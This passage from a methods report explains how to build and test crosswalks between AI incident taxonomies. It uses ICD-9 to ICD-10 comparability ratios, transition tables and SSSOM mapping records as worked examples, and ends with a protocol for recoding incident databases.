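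More detailed taxonomies take more work to link. Comparing MIT's 24 subdomains with the seven harm types on the OECD form means judging 168 pairs, while comparing them with AIAAIC's 69 specific harms means judging 1,656. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships in most cases, because many weak links make a table less useful. That advice suits a table people use to look things up, but it works less well for a table that will support counts, since two categories that overlap only at the edges can still share many cases. For counts, the mapper should judge every pair and write "none" where there is no link, because a blank could also mean that nobody considered the pair.

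For each pair of categories, the mapper reads both full definitions, including any notes on what to exclude, and tries to think of three cases: one that belongs in both categories, one that belongs only in the first and one that belongs only in the second. A mapper who compared only labels would treat "overreliance" in the MIT and AIAAIC taxonomies as the same category, but MIT's is broader. A user with an obsessive belief in a chatbot's accuracy fits both. Someone who wrongly trusts an AI system once, in a medical emergency, fits only MIT's subdomain 5.1. No case comes to mind that fits only AIAAIC's category.

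The method doesn't work when one taxonomy sorts causes and the other sorts harms. A driverless car that misreads a junction and hits a pedestrian belongs under both "lack of robustness" and "physical harm", so those categories overlap. But almost every cause overlaps with almost every harm, so nearly every cell in the table would be marked "overlapping", which makes the table useless. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for similar sets of concepts, such as two versions of one standard. To find out which causes lead to which harms, someone has to code the same incidents for both.

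A second person should then map the same pairs without seeing the first person's answers. This takes longer than having them check the finished table, but people checking a table tend to accept plausible links and rarely notice missing ones. The two mappers then discuss the pairs they disagree on and keep their original answers on file.

The two mappers shouldn't report simple agreement across all the pairs. If each found 20 links among the 168 pairs, with none in common, they would still agree on 128 pairs, or 76%, because both had written "none". Agreement on the pairs that at least one of them linked is more informative, as is a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.

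### Recording the links with SKOS and SSSOM

Mappers can take their terms for these relations from the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a web standard for describing thesauri and classifications. It has five mapping relations. Two categories are an *exactMatch* if people can, with high confidence, use them interchangeably across a wide range of search applications, and a *closeMatch* if they can do so in only some applications. The relations *broadMatch* and *narrowMatch* apply when one category is wider than the other, and *relatedMatch* applies when the two are associated in some unspecified way.

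The direction of broadMatch is easy to get wrong. "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader category, as in "voice-cloning scam broadMatch fraud".

| Cases the mapper can think of | Relation | SKOS term | If A has 100 cases, B has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases that fit both | Same | exactMatch | 100 |
| Some fit both, some only B | A is narrower | broadMatch | At least 100 |
| Some fit both, some only A | A is broader | narrowMatch | At most 100 |
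| Some fit both, some only A, some only B | Overlapping | No precise term | Any number |
| None that fit both | None | No term | Any number |

The last column assumes that both teams code the same incidents and put each one in every category that fits, which many teams don't do. Under MIT's single-category rule, for example, a case can fit one category's definition but count only under another. A crosswalk used for counting should therefore include these assignment rules next to the definitions.

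SKOS also lacks a term for partial overlap, which is probably the most common relation between AI harm categories. It was designed for search, where a few irrelevant results do little damage. NIST's method includes a set of relations that suits statistics better: equal, subset, superset, intersects with and no relationship. A mapper who needs SKOS for compatibility can record an overlap as relatedMatch and describe it in a comment.

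The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a file format for storing such links, one per row. Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model* lists four mandatory fields: the two categories, the relation between them and the justification, which records how the mapper arrived at the link. Optional fields hold the author, reviewer, date, confidence and the version of each taxonomy. The row below is an example made for this report.

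| SSSOM field | Entry |
|---|---|
| subject_id | MIT 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use |
| predicate_id | skos:narrowMatch |
| object_id | AIAAIC, over-reliance |
| mapping_justification | Manual curation |
| author_id | The first mapper |
| confidence | 0.8 |
| comment | MIT also covers a single instance of misplaced trust in an emergency |

The comment is often the most useful field. A sample row in Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* links "apple" in one food list to "apple (whole)" in another as an exact match, with a confidence of 0.95. The comment explains that the mapper rejected a different code because it would have included sliced apples, and the first list contains only whole ones. A later user can check that reasoning but can do little with the 0.95, which records how sure the mapper felt, not how often such links are right.

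The version fields matter because taxonomies change. MIT's taxonomy has two numberings, so a row labeled only "MIT 4.3" could refer to either fraud or weapons.

None of SSSOM's mandatory fields requires a second opinion. It has a field for a reviewer, and Matentzoglu and colleagues describe a curator confirming a colleague's link, but that curator is checking a finished answer, not mapping independently. To preserve an independent second mapping, the two mappers can each save their own file and put the links they agreed on in a third.

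### Why a link can't simply be reversed

The best-known precedent is the General Equivalence Mappings, a crosswalk that US federal health agencies published to help with the move to a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The ICD is the World Health Organization's system of codes for diseases and causes of death, and the US has its own clinical version. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, which had about 14,000 diagnosis codes, to the tenth, ICD-10-CM, which had nearly 70,000.

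The agencies published two files for diagnoses, a forward file that maps old codes to new ones and a backward file that maps new codes to old ones. Otitis media, a common ear infection, shows why both are needed. ICD-9-CM had one code for an unspecified case, and ICD-10-CM has four: right ear, left ear, both ears and ear not specified. The backward file maps all four to the single old code, but the forward file maps the old code only to "ear not specified", because the old record doesn't show which ear was infected.

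Reversing the forward file would therefore leave three of the new codes without a match. A right-ear infection converted to the old code and back would return as "ear not specified", because the first conversion loses the information about which ear was infected. The relation between the codes can still be reversed, because if "right-ear infection" is narrower than "ear infection", then "ear infection" is broader than "right-ear infection".

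Each row also has flags. One marks the link as approximate, meaning the two codes aren't equivalent. Another marks codes with no match, and a third marks cases where one code corresponds to a combination of codes in the other system. For example, ICD-10-CM has a single code for coronary artery disease with unstable angina, but ICD-9-CM needs two. The approximate flag is less informative than the SKOS terms because it doesn't show which code is broader.

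*The discriminatory cost of ICD-10-CM transition between clinical specialties* (Boyd, Li and colleagues, 2013) treated the old and new codes as points in a network and the mappings between them as arrows. It classed 36% of the diagnosis mappings as "convoluted", meaning that several old and new codes were entangled and the arrows in one direction didn't mirror those in the other. The share ranged from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. Convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of the costs in billing data from 24,008 emergency department visits.

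The variation between specialties suggests that a single quality figure for an AI crosswalk could be misleading. A table might link privacy categories very accurately but be useless for misinformation. The medical mapping should also have been relatively easy, because ICD-10-CM succeeded ICD-9-CM and kept its purpose and much of its structure, whereas CSET and AIAAIC developed their harm taxonomies separately.

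### Chaining two crosswalks

An analyst who has one crosswalk from taxonomy A to taxonomy B and another from B to C may be tempted to chain them to get from A to C. If the MIT repository served as a hub for the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues merged, comparing any two of those documents would involve such a chain.

Some chains of mappings are logically valid. If every case in category A belongs in B, and every case in B belongs in C, then every case in A belongs in C. *OxO2* (2025) describes a mapping browser that automatically applies such rules to SSSOM files and derives only the links that follow from the rules.

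Other chains don't establish any relation between the categories they connect. For example, academic cheating and deepfake pornography are both narrower than MIT's fraud subdomain, so a chain through it would connect them, although they have no obvious cases in common. Software can avoid this mistake only if the crosswalk records how the two categories in each pair are related, which a two-column table doesn't do.

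Errors also build up along a chain of crosswalks. If each crosswalk sends 90% of cases to the right category, errors are independent, and no crosswalk corrects an earlier mistake, then two crosswalks together get 81% of cases right and three get about 73%. SKOS addresses part of this problem by allowing software to chain exact matches but not close matches, because small differences can add up until the first and last categories have little in common.

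### Splitting a category with fixed weights

One-to-many links cause a different problem for an analyst who needs numbers, because the crosswalk alone doesn't give the share of cases that belongs in each new category. For example, a database might have a single "misinformation" category whose cases a newer taxonomy divides into false information, fraud and political disinformation.

In year one, the database has 300 misinformation cases. Someone reads them all and finds that 60% are false information, 30% are fraud and 10% are political disinformation. The analyst adds these percentages to the crosswalk as weights. In year two, there are 400 cases, and nobody reads them. The analyst applies the old weights, although the true split is now 40% false information, 50% fraud and 10% political disinformation.

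| New category | Year one | Year two, predicted | Year two, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 180 | 240 | 160 |
| Fraud | 90 | 120 | 200 |
| Political disinformation | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 400 | 400 |

The weights predict 120 fraud cases when there are 200. Fraud appears to have grown by a third when it has more than doubled, and false information appears to have grown by a third when it has fallen by 11%. The total is still correct, so the analyst can't detect these errors from the output.

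Fixed weights make every part grow at the same rate as the whole. The fraud trend in the converted data is the misinformation trend multiplied by 0.3, so it would look the same whatever happened to fraud. Comparability ratios have the same weakness if an analyst applies them to later years without checking them.

Weights work reasonably well if the mix of cases is stable. That seems unlikely for AI fraud, because a cheap new voice-cloning tool could change the mix within months. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 400 year-two cases would expose the problem here. The share of fraud in the sample would usually be within about nine percentage points of the true 50%, which is well above the 30% that the weights assume. Without a sample, it's safer to publish the misinformation total without splitting it.

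### IBM's links between risk lists

IBM has built the most developed set of links between AI risk taxonomies. Its AI Risk Atlas groups risks by where they originate, such as a model's input or its output. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes this catalogue and an open-source toolkit, Risk Atlas Nexus, which links it to the OWASP, NIST and MIT lists, among others. Bagehorn and colleagues wanted to help organisations that have already sorted their systems under one taxonomy and want to use another. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of taxonomies at nine.

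IBM stores the links in SSSOM, so each one has a stated relation and a justification. That is much better than a two-column table, though the links still suit some uses more than others. For example, the atlas's page on hallucination lists two related risks: "confabulation" in NIST's framework, which is close to a synonym, and "overreliance" in version 1.1 of the OWASP list. A developer who wants advice on hallucination will probably find both links useful. But a model can produce a false statement that nobody relies on, so an analyst who treated hallucination and overreliance as equivalent would mix model errors with human ones. The OWASP link also depends on the version, because the 2025 edition uses the same entry number, LLM09, for misinformation.

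People can create the links by hand or have software suggest them. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes two automatic methods. One converts the text of each risk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for risks with similar embeddings. The other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. The sample script keeps suggestions from either method, so it will tend to produce a long list for people to prune.

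IBM calls human verification "essential". In *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates*, it tells outside contributors to verify their own files before submitting them, but the instructions include no step in which a second person independently maps the same risks. IBM's package page for the software, *ai atlas nexus*, describes the mappings as "proposed", which seems accurate.

Neither paper reports a test of whether the links are correct. Vejsbjerg and colleagues mention more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, which is evidence that people want such a tool. But users who like it may never have checked a link against the two definitions.

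### NIST's crosswalks for its AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a dozen entries that link the framework or its companion documents to other material, including international standards and guidelines from Japan, Korea and Singapore. NIST made some of the entries, and others came from Microsoft, foreign government bodies and the US standards committee INCITS.

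NIST publishes a submitted crosswalk only after its staff confirm that it accurately reflects the framework, links to a free resource and contains no advertising. NIST states that a listing doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other. NIST's page doesn't mention anyone repeating the mapping independently.

In NIST's method, a "concept crosswalk" records only that two concepts are related, not how. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) is a typical example. It lists clauses of an international risk-management standard under each of the AI RMF's four functions. The clause on recording and reporting appears under map, measure and manage, with no reason or type of relation given for any of the three. A compliance officer can use the crosswalk to find the right clauses to read, but can't tell from it whether following a clause would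 satisfy the function.

INCITS names a clause on communication and consultation that has no counterpart in the NIST framework, so readers know that its absence from the table is deliberate. Many mappers forget to name unmatched items.

NIST's crosswalks mostly link recommended activities and principles, not types of harm or incident. Even a perfect set wouldn't help anyone convert incident counts.

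### AIRO and VAIR as a shared vocabulary

Another approach is to define a common set of terms and describe every system and risk with them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two such vocabularies. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 general concepts, such as "risk source" and "impact", and the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) has 402 specific concepts, including 44 risk sources and 118 purposes for using AI.

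The two vocabularies draw mainly on the EU's AI Act and international standards, and AIRO records the source of each definition. These sources define risk differently. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while the ISO standard on risk vocabulary defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive. Golpayegani and colleagues judged neither definition suitable and wrote a third, limited to potential harm from AI systems.

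A source note shows where a definition came from but not how it compares with similar ones elsewhere, so it is less informative than a mapping relation. But AIRO, unlike a crosswalk, gives causes and harms separate places in the same description. A coder could record the Kenwood false alarm with the detector's error as the risk source, the armed police response as the consequence and the student's loss of liberty as the impact (author's illustration). The coder would not have to decide whether "robustness" matches "rights violation".

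These vocabularies have had more outside review than IBM's or NIST's links. A community group of the web standards body W3C discussed the concepts and accepted them into its own vocabulary by consensus. Golpayegani and colleagues also used software to check for contradictions and common design faults. They then modelled three systems: an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's identity check for drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence.

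The three examples show that the terms can describe real cases when their inventors apply them. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of illustrative examples, and they don't report a trial in which two people described the same system separately. They point to reuse as further evidence. They analysed 63 works citing AIRO and found that 22 reused it, and they note that IBM built part of its toolkit on it. Reuse suggests that the concepts are convenient, but it's weak evidence that different users would apply them in the same way.

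### What coverage tables leave out

Papers that introduce a new taxonomy often include a table with the new categories down the side, older taxonomies across the top and a mark in each cell to show whether the older taxonomy covers the category. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) compares its 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten earlier classifications in this way. Each of the 150 cells is marked as a full match, a partial match or no match.

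They found full matches for discriminatory outcomes in nine of the ten classifications and for physical risks in seven, but none for operational or strategic failures. They conclude that existing classifications weren't designed for the risks that agents bring to a workplace.

The conclusion is plausible, and a coverage table is a quick way to look for gaps. But the marks combine relations that a crosswalk would distinguish. A "partial match" means that the older taxonomy covers only part of the new category. The older category might fall entirely within the new one, or the two might overlap, with each covering things the other doesn't. An analyst would need to know which before using the link to compare counts. "Full match" is also ambiguous, because a mapper could use it whether the older category is equivalent to the new one or much broader.

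The direction of comparison also matters. La Malfa and colleagues checked how well the older taxonomies cover theirs, but not the reverse. Comparing general taxonomies against a new one with fine distinctions about workplaces will nearly always reveal gaps in the general ones, and the reverse comparison would reveal gaps in the new one. The people who designed the new taxonomy also filled in the cells, and their account of the mapping mentions no independent second mapper. This is a real weakness for categories such as "strategic failures", where a match depends on how generously one reads an old definition.

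The same paper has evidence that coverage doesn't predict how people will use a taxonomy. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify 130 workplace risks under three taxonomies, including MIT's Domain Taxonomy. MIT's is one of only two in the coverage table with a full match for manipulative behaviour by agents. But when the workers used it, 52% of their classifications went into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

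## Testing the link by classifying the same cases twice

A crosswalk records how someone who has read the definitions thinks two categories should relate. It doesn't show how many cases change category in practice. To measure that, coders have to classify the same cases under both taxonomies, a method called *dual classification*.

Statisticians who count causes of death have used this method for decades, because each revision of the ICD disrupts their trends. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how the United States prepared for the tenth revision, which applied to deaths from 1999 onward. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles the country's death statistics, recoded under ICD-10 death certificates from 1996 that it had already coded under ICD-9. Because the deaths were the same, any difference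 between the two counts had to come from the coding.

### Calculating the comparability ratio

For each cause of death, NCHS divided the new count by the old one. The result is the *comparability ratio*:

*C* = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

In the 1996 sample, for example, 17,791 deaths counted as septicemia (blood poisoning) under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, so the ratio is 1.19.

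The ratio of the two counts means little unless both categories are defined to cover the same causes of death. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* gives the example of accidents. The standard list of causes for ICD-9 combined accidents with adverse effects, such as harm from medical treatment, while the list for ICD-10 has accidents alone. Dividing the ICD-10 count by the ICD-9 count would therefore show a fall in accidents partly because adverse effects had been removed. To avoid this, NCHS worked out which ICD-9 codes matched each category on the new list before calculating any ratios. The dual classification then tested this crosswalk.

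The first results covered 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths in 1996, or 80%. These were not a random sample, because software did most of the coding and rejected more than 450,000 certificates, often for mentioning rare causes, deaths in pregnancy or complications of surgery. Staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejected certificates by hand when the results came out in 2001, so Anderson and colleagues called their ratios preliminary. The final file has both sets of codes for all but 0.9% of 2,318,212 records.

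Both versions are in circulation. *Comparability ratio*, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page updated in September 2026, lists the final values.

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |
| HIV disease | 1.0637 | 1.0821 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.8527 | 0.9527 |

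Anderson and colleagues assumed that the missing certificates would move between categories in much the same way as the rest, which seems to have been wrong for HIV. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) gives counts from the final file. Subtracting the preliminary counts leaves 7,318 HIV deaths under ICD-9 and 8,352 under ICD-10. If NCHS didn't change the codes of the earlier records, the late certificates had a ratio of about 1.14, compared with 1.06 for the others. The same subtraction for Alzheimer's disease gives 1.82, compared with 1.55.

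Anyone who recodes AI incidents with a language model and sets aside the ones it can't handle could underestimate the effect of changing taxonomies, because the difficult cases may well be the ones whose classifications change most.

### Applying a ratio to an old count

In 1998, its last year using ICD-9, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The preliminary count for 1999 was 63,686, an apparent fall of 30.7%.

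Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio makes the two years comparable. The result, 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144, is roughly how many deaths NCHS would have assigned to influenza and pneumonia in 1998 if it had already been using ICD-10. The fall from that figure is 0.7%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the change in classification.

The ratio has a standard error of 0.0018, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.6947 to 0.7016. Anderson and colleagues combine this with the random variation in yearly deaths, whose standard error is about the square root of the count. The adjusted 1998 figure then has a standard error of about 269 deaths, compared with about 252 for the 1999 figure, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 369. The remaining fall of 458 deaths is only 1.2 times that, so it could easily be due to chance (author's calculation).

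The adjustment can also reverse a trend. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* lists 1,909 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in the state in 1998 and 1,423 in 1999, a fall of 25%. With the adjusted 1998 figure of 1,333, deaths instead rose by 7%.

### Rules move cases as well as definitions

The main cause of the break was a change in the rule for choosing among several conditions on the same certificate, not a narrower definition of pneumonia in ICD-10.

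On a US death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to death in Part I and any other contributing conditions in Part II. For the statistics, coders assign each death one *underlying cause*, normally the disease or injury that started the chain. If the condition they first choose is an obvious consequence of another one on the certificate, they must switch to the other one. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. When a certificate mentions both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, coders are now more likely to count a stroke. Some deaths therefore moved from pneumonia to stroke, heart disease, cancer and several other causes, although the certificates were the same.

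MIT's Domain Taxonomy has a similar rule, which requires coders to pick the single most relevant subdomain. If its maintainers told coders to prioritize the last human decision before the harm, the Kenwood false alarm would probably move from 7.3 (lack of robustness) to 5.1 (overreliance), even though neither definition had changed. A crosswalk that compared only the definitions would not show this change.

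The Alzheimer's break came more from what the category included. Under ICD-9, coders needed a definite diagnosis and filed terms such as "Alzheimer's dementia" under presenile dementia, but under ICD-10 any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the added deaths would have been coded as presenile dementia under ICD-9. The HIV break came mostly from a rule about plausible causes. ICD-9 let coders accept only a few cancers as consequences of HIV, while ICD-10 lets them accept any cancer.

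Motor vehicle accidents show how much a small convention can matter. ICD-9 let coders assume that a vehicle in a crash on a road was a motor vehicle. ICD-10 required the certificate to say so, and the category shrank by 15%. NCHS then let US coders make the assumption again for accidents on a highway or road, which raised its estimate of the ratio from 0.8527 to 0.9754 even though the taxonomy was still ICD-10.

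Software errors also affect the ratio. Bacterial sepsis in newborns had a preliminary ratio of 0.9144, an apparent fall of 9% that Anderson and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the ICD-10 software. They expected the category to grow once NCHS had fixed the errors. A comparability ratio therefore measures the effect of everything that differed between the two rounds of coding, including the new taxonomy.

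These shifts were large enough to change the ranking of causes. Among the same 1996 deaths, Alzheimer's disease moved from outside the top ten under ICD-9 to eighth under ICD-10, and chronic liver disease dropped off the list. Rankings also depend on how finely causes are divided. Anderson (2001), in *Deaths*, notes that lung cancer would have been the third leading cause in 1999 if the official list had ranked it separately from other cancers. A "top ten AI harms" list would be at least as sensitive to how its compilers divide the categories.

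### A ratio of 1 can conceal many moves

The comparability ratio reflects only the net change in a category's size, so it is 1 whenever as many cases leave the category as join it, however many move. Suppose coders classify 300 AI incidents under both an old taxonomy and a new one, each with categories called privacy, fraud and safety. In the table below, the rows give each incident's old category and the columns give its new one.

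| | New: privacy | New: fraud | New: safety | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: privacy | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| Old: fraud | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Old: safety | 10 | 5 | 105 | 120 |
| New total | 100 | 90 | 110 | 300 |

This is a *transition table*. Privacy has 100 cases under each taxonomy, so its ratio is 1, but only 70 of the cases are the same. Thirty moved out and thirty others moved in, and the ratio doesn't show these 60 moves. The table does, and it also shows that most of the cases that moved out are now under fraud.

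Richardson's counts from the final mortality file have real examples.

| Cause of death | Under both | ICD-9 only | ICD-10 only | Ratio | Share of ICD-9 deaths that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 712 | 31 | 31 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Malnutrition | 2,492 | 1,015 | 1,043 | 1.01 | 29% |
| HIV disease | 30,631 | 273 | 2,810 | 1.08 | 1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20,597 | 695 | 13,070 | 1.58 | 3% |
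| Pneumonia | 55,687 | 26,615 | 1,485 | 0.69 | 32% |

Influenza and malnutrition are equally stable by their ratios, but nearly all influenza deaths stayed in their category, while more than a quarter of malnutrition deaths were exchanged for others. Alzheimer's disease has by far the largest ratio in the table because it gained many cases while retaining 97% of its old ones.

The ratio may be enough for someone who publishes only an annual total, but not for someone who wants to know what the cases have in common. If a new taxonomy replaces 30 face-recognition cases in the privacy category with 30 data leaks, the privacy total stays the same, but a regulator who reads those cases to decide which products to inspect will reach a different decision.

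Comparisons between groups can also be distorted if each group's cases were coded under a different taxonomy. Richardson calculated the effect for a study of workplace risks that uses ICD-9 for one group's deaths and ICD-10 for the other's. The ICD-9 category for renal failure captured only 72% of the deaths that belong there under ICD-10. In the most extreme case, where all the exposed workers have ICD-9 codes and all the unexposed workers have ICD-10 codes, a true doubling of risk would look like an increase of about 44%. For lung cancer, the distortion was at most 2%. Someone comparing face-recognition incidents with chatbot incidents would face the same problem if most of the face-recognition incidents were older and had codes from an earlier taxonomy.

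### Ratios go out of date

NCHS calculated its ratios from deaths in 1996, but analysts needed them for the change between 1998 and 1999. The gap probably made little difference for most causes, but it mattered for Alzheimer's disease because doctors were writing terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more death certificates every year.

Under ICD-9, deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose from 21,397 in 1996 to 22,725 in 1998, while deaths from presenile dementia rose much faster, from 11,877 to 15,672. ICD-10 puts nearly all of both groups under Alzheimer's disease. Dividing the combined deaths by the ICD-9 Alzheimer's count gives a ratio of about 1.56 for 1996 and 1.69 for 1998. Anderson and colleagues thought the 1999 value could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. They also suspected that their HIV ratio was slightly too low for later years.

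The final count of Alzheimer's deaths for 1999 was 44,536. Adjusting the 1998 count by the final ratio of 1.5812 gives 35,933, so deaths seem to have risen by 24% in a year. California Healthline's *‘Few Surprises’ in New CDC Report on Death Rates* gives the same increase. With a ratio of 1.69, the adjusted count is about 38,400 and the rise is 16%. About a third of the apparent increase therefore came from using a two-year-old ratio (author's calculation).

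Ratios can also fit one place better than another. Wisconsin's 513 Alzheimer's deaths in 1998 become 797 after adjustment, but the state recorded 1,169 in 1999. Even a ratio of 1.9 would raise the 1998 figure only to 975. Perhaps deaths really did jump, or perhaps Wisconsin's doctors were especially likely to use the phrases that ICD-10 newly counted. We can't tell which from a national ratio. CDC similarly warns about applying its ratios to separate age, race or sex groups, since their mix of causes may differ. A ratio from a worldwide AI incident database could likewise mislead when applied to one country or industry.

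### Estimating a break without dual codes

If nobody has classified the same cases twice, an analyst can still try to estimate a break from the series itself. Analysts usually do this with an *interrupted time series*, fitting one trend to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the two trends at the changeover.

US hospitals' adoption of ICD-10-CM in October 2015 suits this design because the change had a definite date. Suppose opioid-related hospital stays had been rising by 10 a month and reached 1,000 in September. The trend predicts 1,010 for October. If the new trend instead starts at 1,150, the estimated break is 140 stays, or 14%.

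This takes far less work than recoding, but the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed that month, such as a new drug on the street or a new billing rule. The method also needs a fairly steady trend before and after that month. AI incident counts rarely have one, since a single widely reported product launch can double the cases in a category. The result is also only a net figure, which doesn't show which cases moved or where they went. Crosswalks such as the General Equivalence Mappings don't provide that information either, because they list codes and contain no patient records.

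The eleventh revision, ICD-11, will need the same work. It has been in effect internationally since 2022, but CDC's table, as updated in September 2026, still covers only the move from the ninth revision to the tenth. The table therefore can't be used to adjust US death counts to ICD-11.

### How close AI databases have come

No AI incident database appears to have published comparability ratios or a transition table, although some have much of what they would need to do so.

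The AI Incident Database holds codes from several taxonomies for some of the same incidents. Comparing the two versions of CSET's taxonomy would be more promising than comparing CSET's harms with GMF's technical failures, which have no matching categories and so wouldn't give useful ratios. Of the 214 incidents with codes from CSET's harm framework, any that were already in the database in 2021 should also have codes from its first taxonomy.

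The OECD is in an even better position because of its work re-annotating older incidents in its monitor. If it kept the labels from before its 2024 change of method, it could produce a full transition table with very little extra work. Re-annotation makes the series consistent, but without such a table, someone who cited the monitor's figures in early 2024 can't tell how much of any difference from today's figures comes from the new method.

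La Malfa and colleagues came closest to this design when they had workers use three taxonomies to classify descriptions of possible risks. The results can't be used to adjust a count of incidents, because the workers didn't classify actual incidents.

### A protocol for AI incident data

The mortality study suggests a procedure for editors who are about to revise an AI database's taxonomy. First, both rounds of coding should use the same saved documents. NCHS had to exclude 21,290 records from its final comparison, partly because it had lost some of the original input files and partly because corrections to some certificates had reached only the ICD-9 version. AI incident files also change. In the Kenwood case, the student's trauma went from potential to actual as later reports came out. If the old codes used the early articles and the new codes used the later reports, a difference caused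 by the evidence would look like an effect of the taxonomy. Like NCHS, the editors should keep excluded cases in the file with a flag, so that others can check whether they were unusual.

The same coders should also apply both taxonomies. If people assigned the old codes and a language model assigns the new ones, the ratio will reflect both the change of categories and the change of coder. Coders aren't perfectly consistent either, so some of them should reclassify perhaps 200 incidents under the old taxonomy. If 10% of those incidents change category even though the taxonomy is the same, then a finding that 30% change under the new taxonomy overstates its effect.

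The number of cases matters most within each category. For a category with *a* cases under both taxonomies, *b* under the old one only and *c* under the new one only, the standard error of the ratio is approximately:

√[*a*(1 − *C*)² + *bC*² + *c*] ÷ (*a* + *b*)

This gives a standard error of 0.0069 for Richardson's Alzheimer's counts, close to the 0.0071 that Anderson and colleagues published for their smaller sample. In the invented privacy example it gives 0.077, so a ratio of 1 based on 100 cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 1.15. The old category would need about 240 cases to narrow that interval to between 0.90 and 1.10 with the same turnover. If only 10% of cases left the category and the same number joined it, 80 cases would be enough.

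Few AI categories are that large. NCHS generally withheld a ratio if either count was below 20, or if the comparison included less than half of a cause's deaths. In the AI Incident Database's snapshot of MIT codes, the system-safety domain has only eight incidents outside subdomain 7.3, so none of its other subdomains would reach 20. For databases of about a thousand incidents, it is sensible to classify every incident twice and publish ratios only for broad categories.

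Analysts can take a sample from a larger database, but a simple random sample will contain few rare cases. Suppose a database has 2,000 incidents, 100 of them in a rare category such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 from that category. It's better to take all 100 and add 300 chosen at random from the other 1,900. The analyst then has to give each of those 300 a weight of about 6.3, because together they represent 1,900 incidents.

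If 80 of the rare cases stay in the category and 6 of the 300 others join it, the unweighted new total is 86 and the ratio is 0.86, as if the category had shrunk. With weights, the 6 represent 38 incidents, so the new total is 118 and the ratio is 1.18. This ratio is still very uncertain because it depends on only 6 cases, and its confidence interval runs from below 0.9 to almost 1.5. Oversampling the old category does little to narrow the interval, since the uncertainty comes from cases that join from elsewhere. Editors can instead use a keyword search or language model to find incidents that look likely to join, and sample more heavily from those.

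The editors should publish the whole transition table, from which anyone can calculate the ratios, and preferably the codes for each incident too. Richardson could count the moves in each category years later because NCHS had released its dual-coded records. A single table like the privacy example works only if each incident has one category. Where coders can assign several, as in the AIAAIC and OECD schemes, each category needs three counts: incidents assigned to it under both taxonomies, under the old one only, and under the new one only.

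Finally, the two taxonomies should overlap in time. The Alzheimer's ratio was less accurate because NCHS measured it on deaths from three years before the switch, and AI incidents probably change faster than causes of death. The editors could reasonably classify every new incident under both taxonomies for the first year after a revision and publish both sets of totals. After that, they could classify a small sample under the old taxonomy each year. If a category's ratio drifts by more than sampling error would explain, they should replace the original ratio with a new one each year.

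## Writing the rules that coders follow

When US death statistics moved to ICD-10, nearly a third of pneumonia deaths were reclassified under other causes, mainly because of a new rule for choosing among the conditions listed on a death certificate. AI incident codebooks also need such rules. With only a list of definitions, a coder can't tell whether an event and the lawsuit that follows it are one case or two, or what to do when a case fits two categories.

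### What counts as one case

Coders could count news reports, events, victims or AI systems. The AI Incident Database counts events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a report as evidence about an event, so they add a second article or a later lawsuit to the existing record. This prevents a widely reported event from being counted more than once. The opposite error is to merge separate events because the sources describe them together. Paeth and colleagues found that reports on car accidents often group many crashes involving the same car model without the details needed to separate them.

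Harms that build up over years are hard to divide into separate incidents. Using a risk-prediction system, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The database records this as one incident, though each family could be counted as a case. Using one record keeps a single programme from dominating the yearly total, but it also gives that programme the same weight as one false alarm at one school. Adding a separate field for the number of people harmed largely solves this problem.

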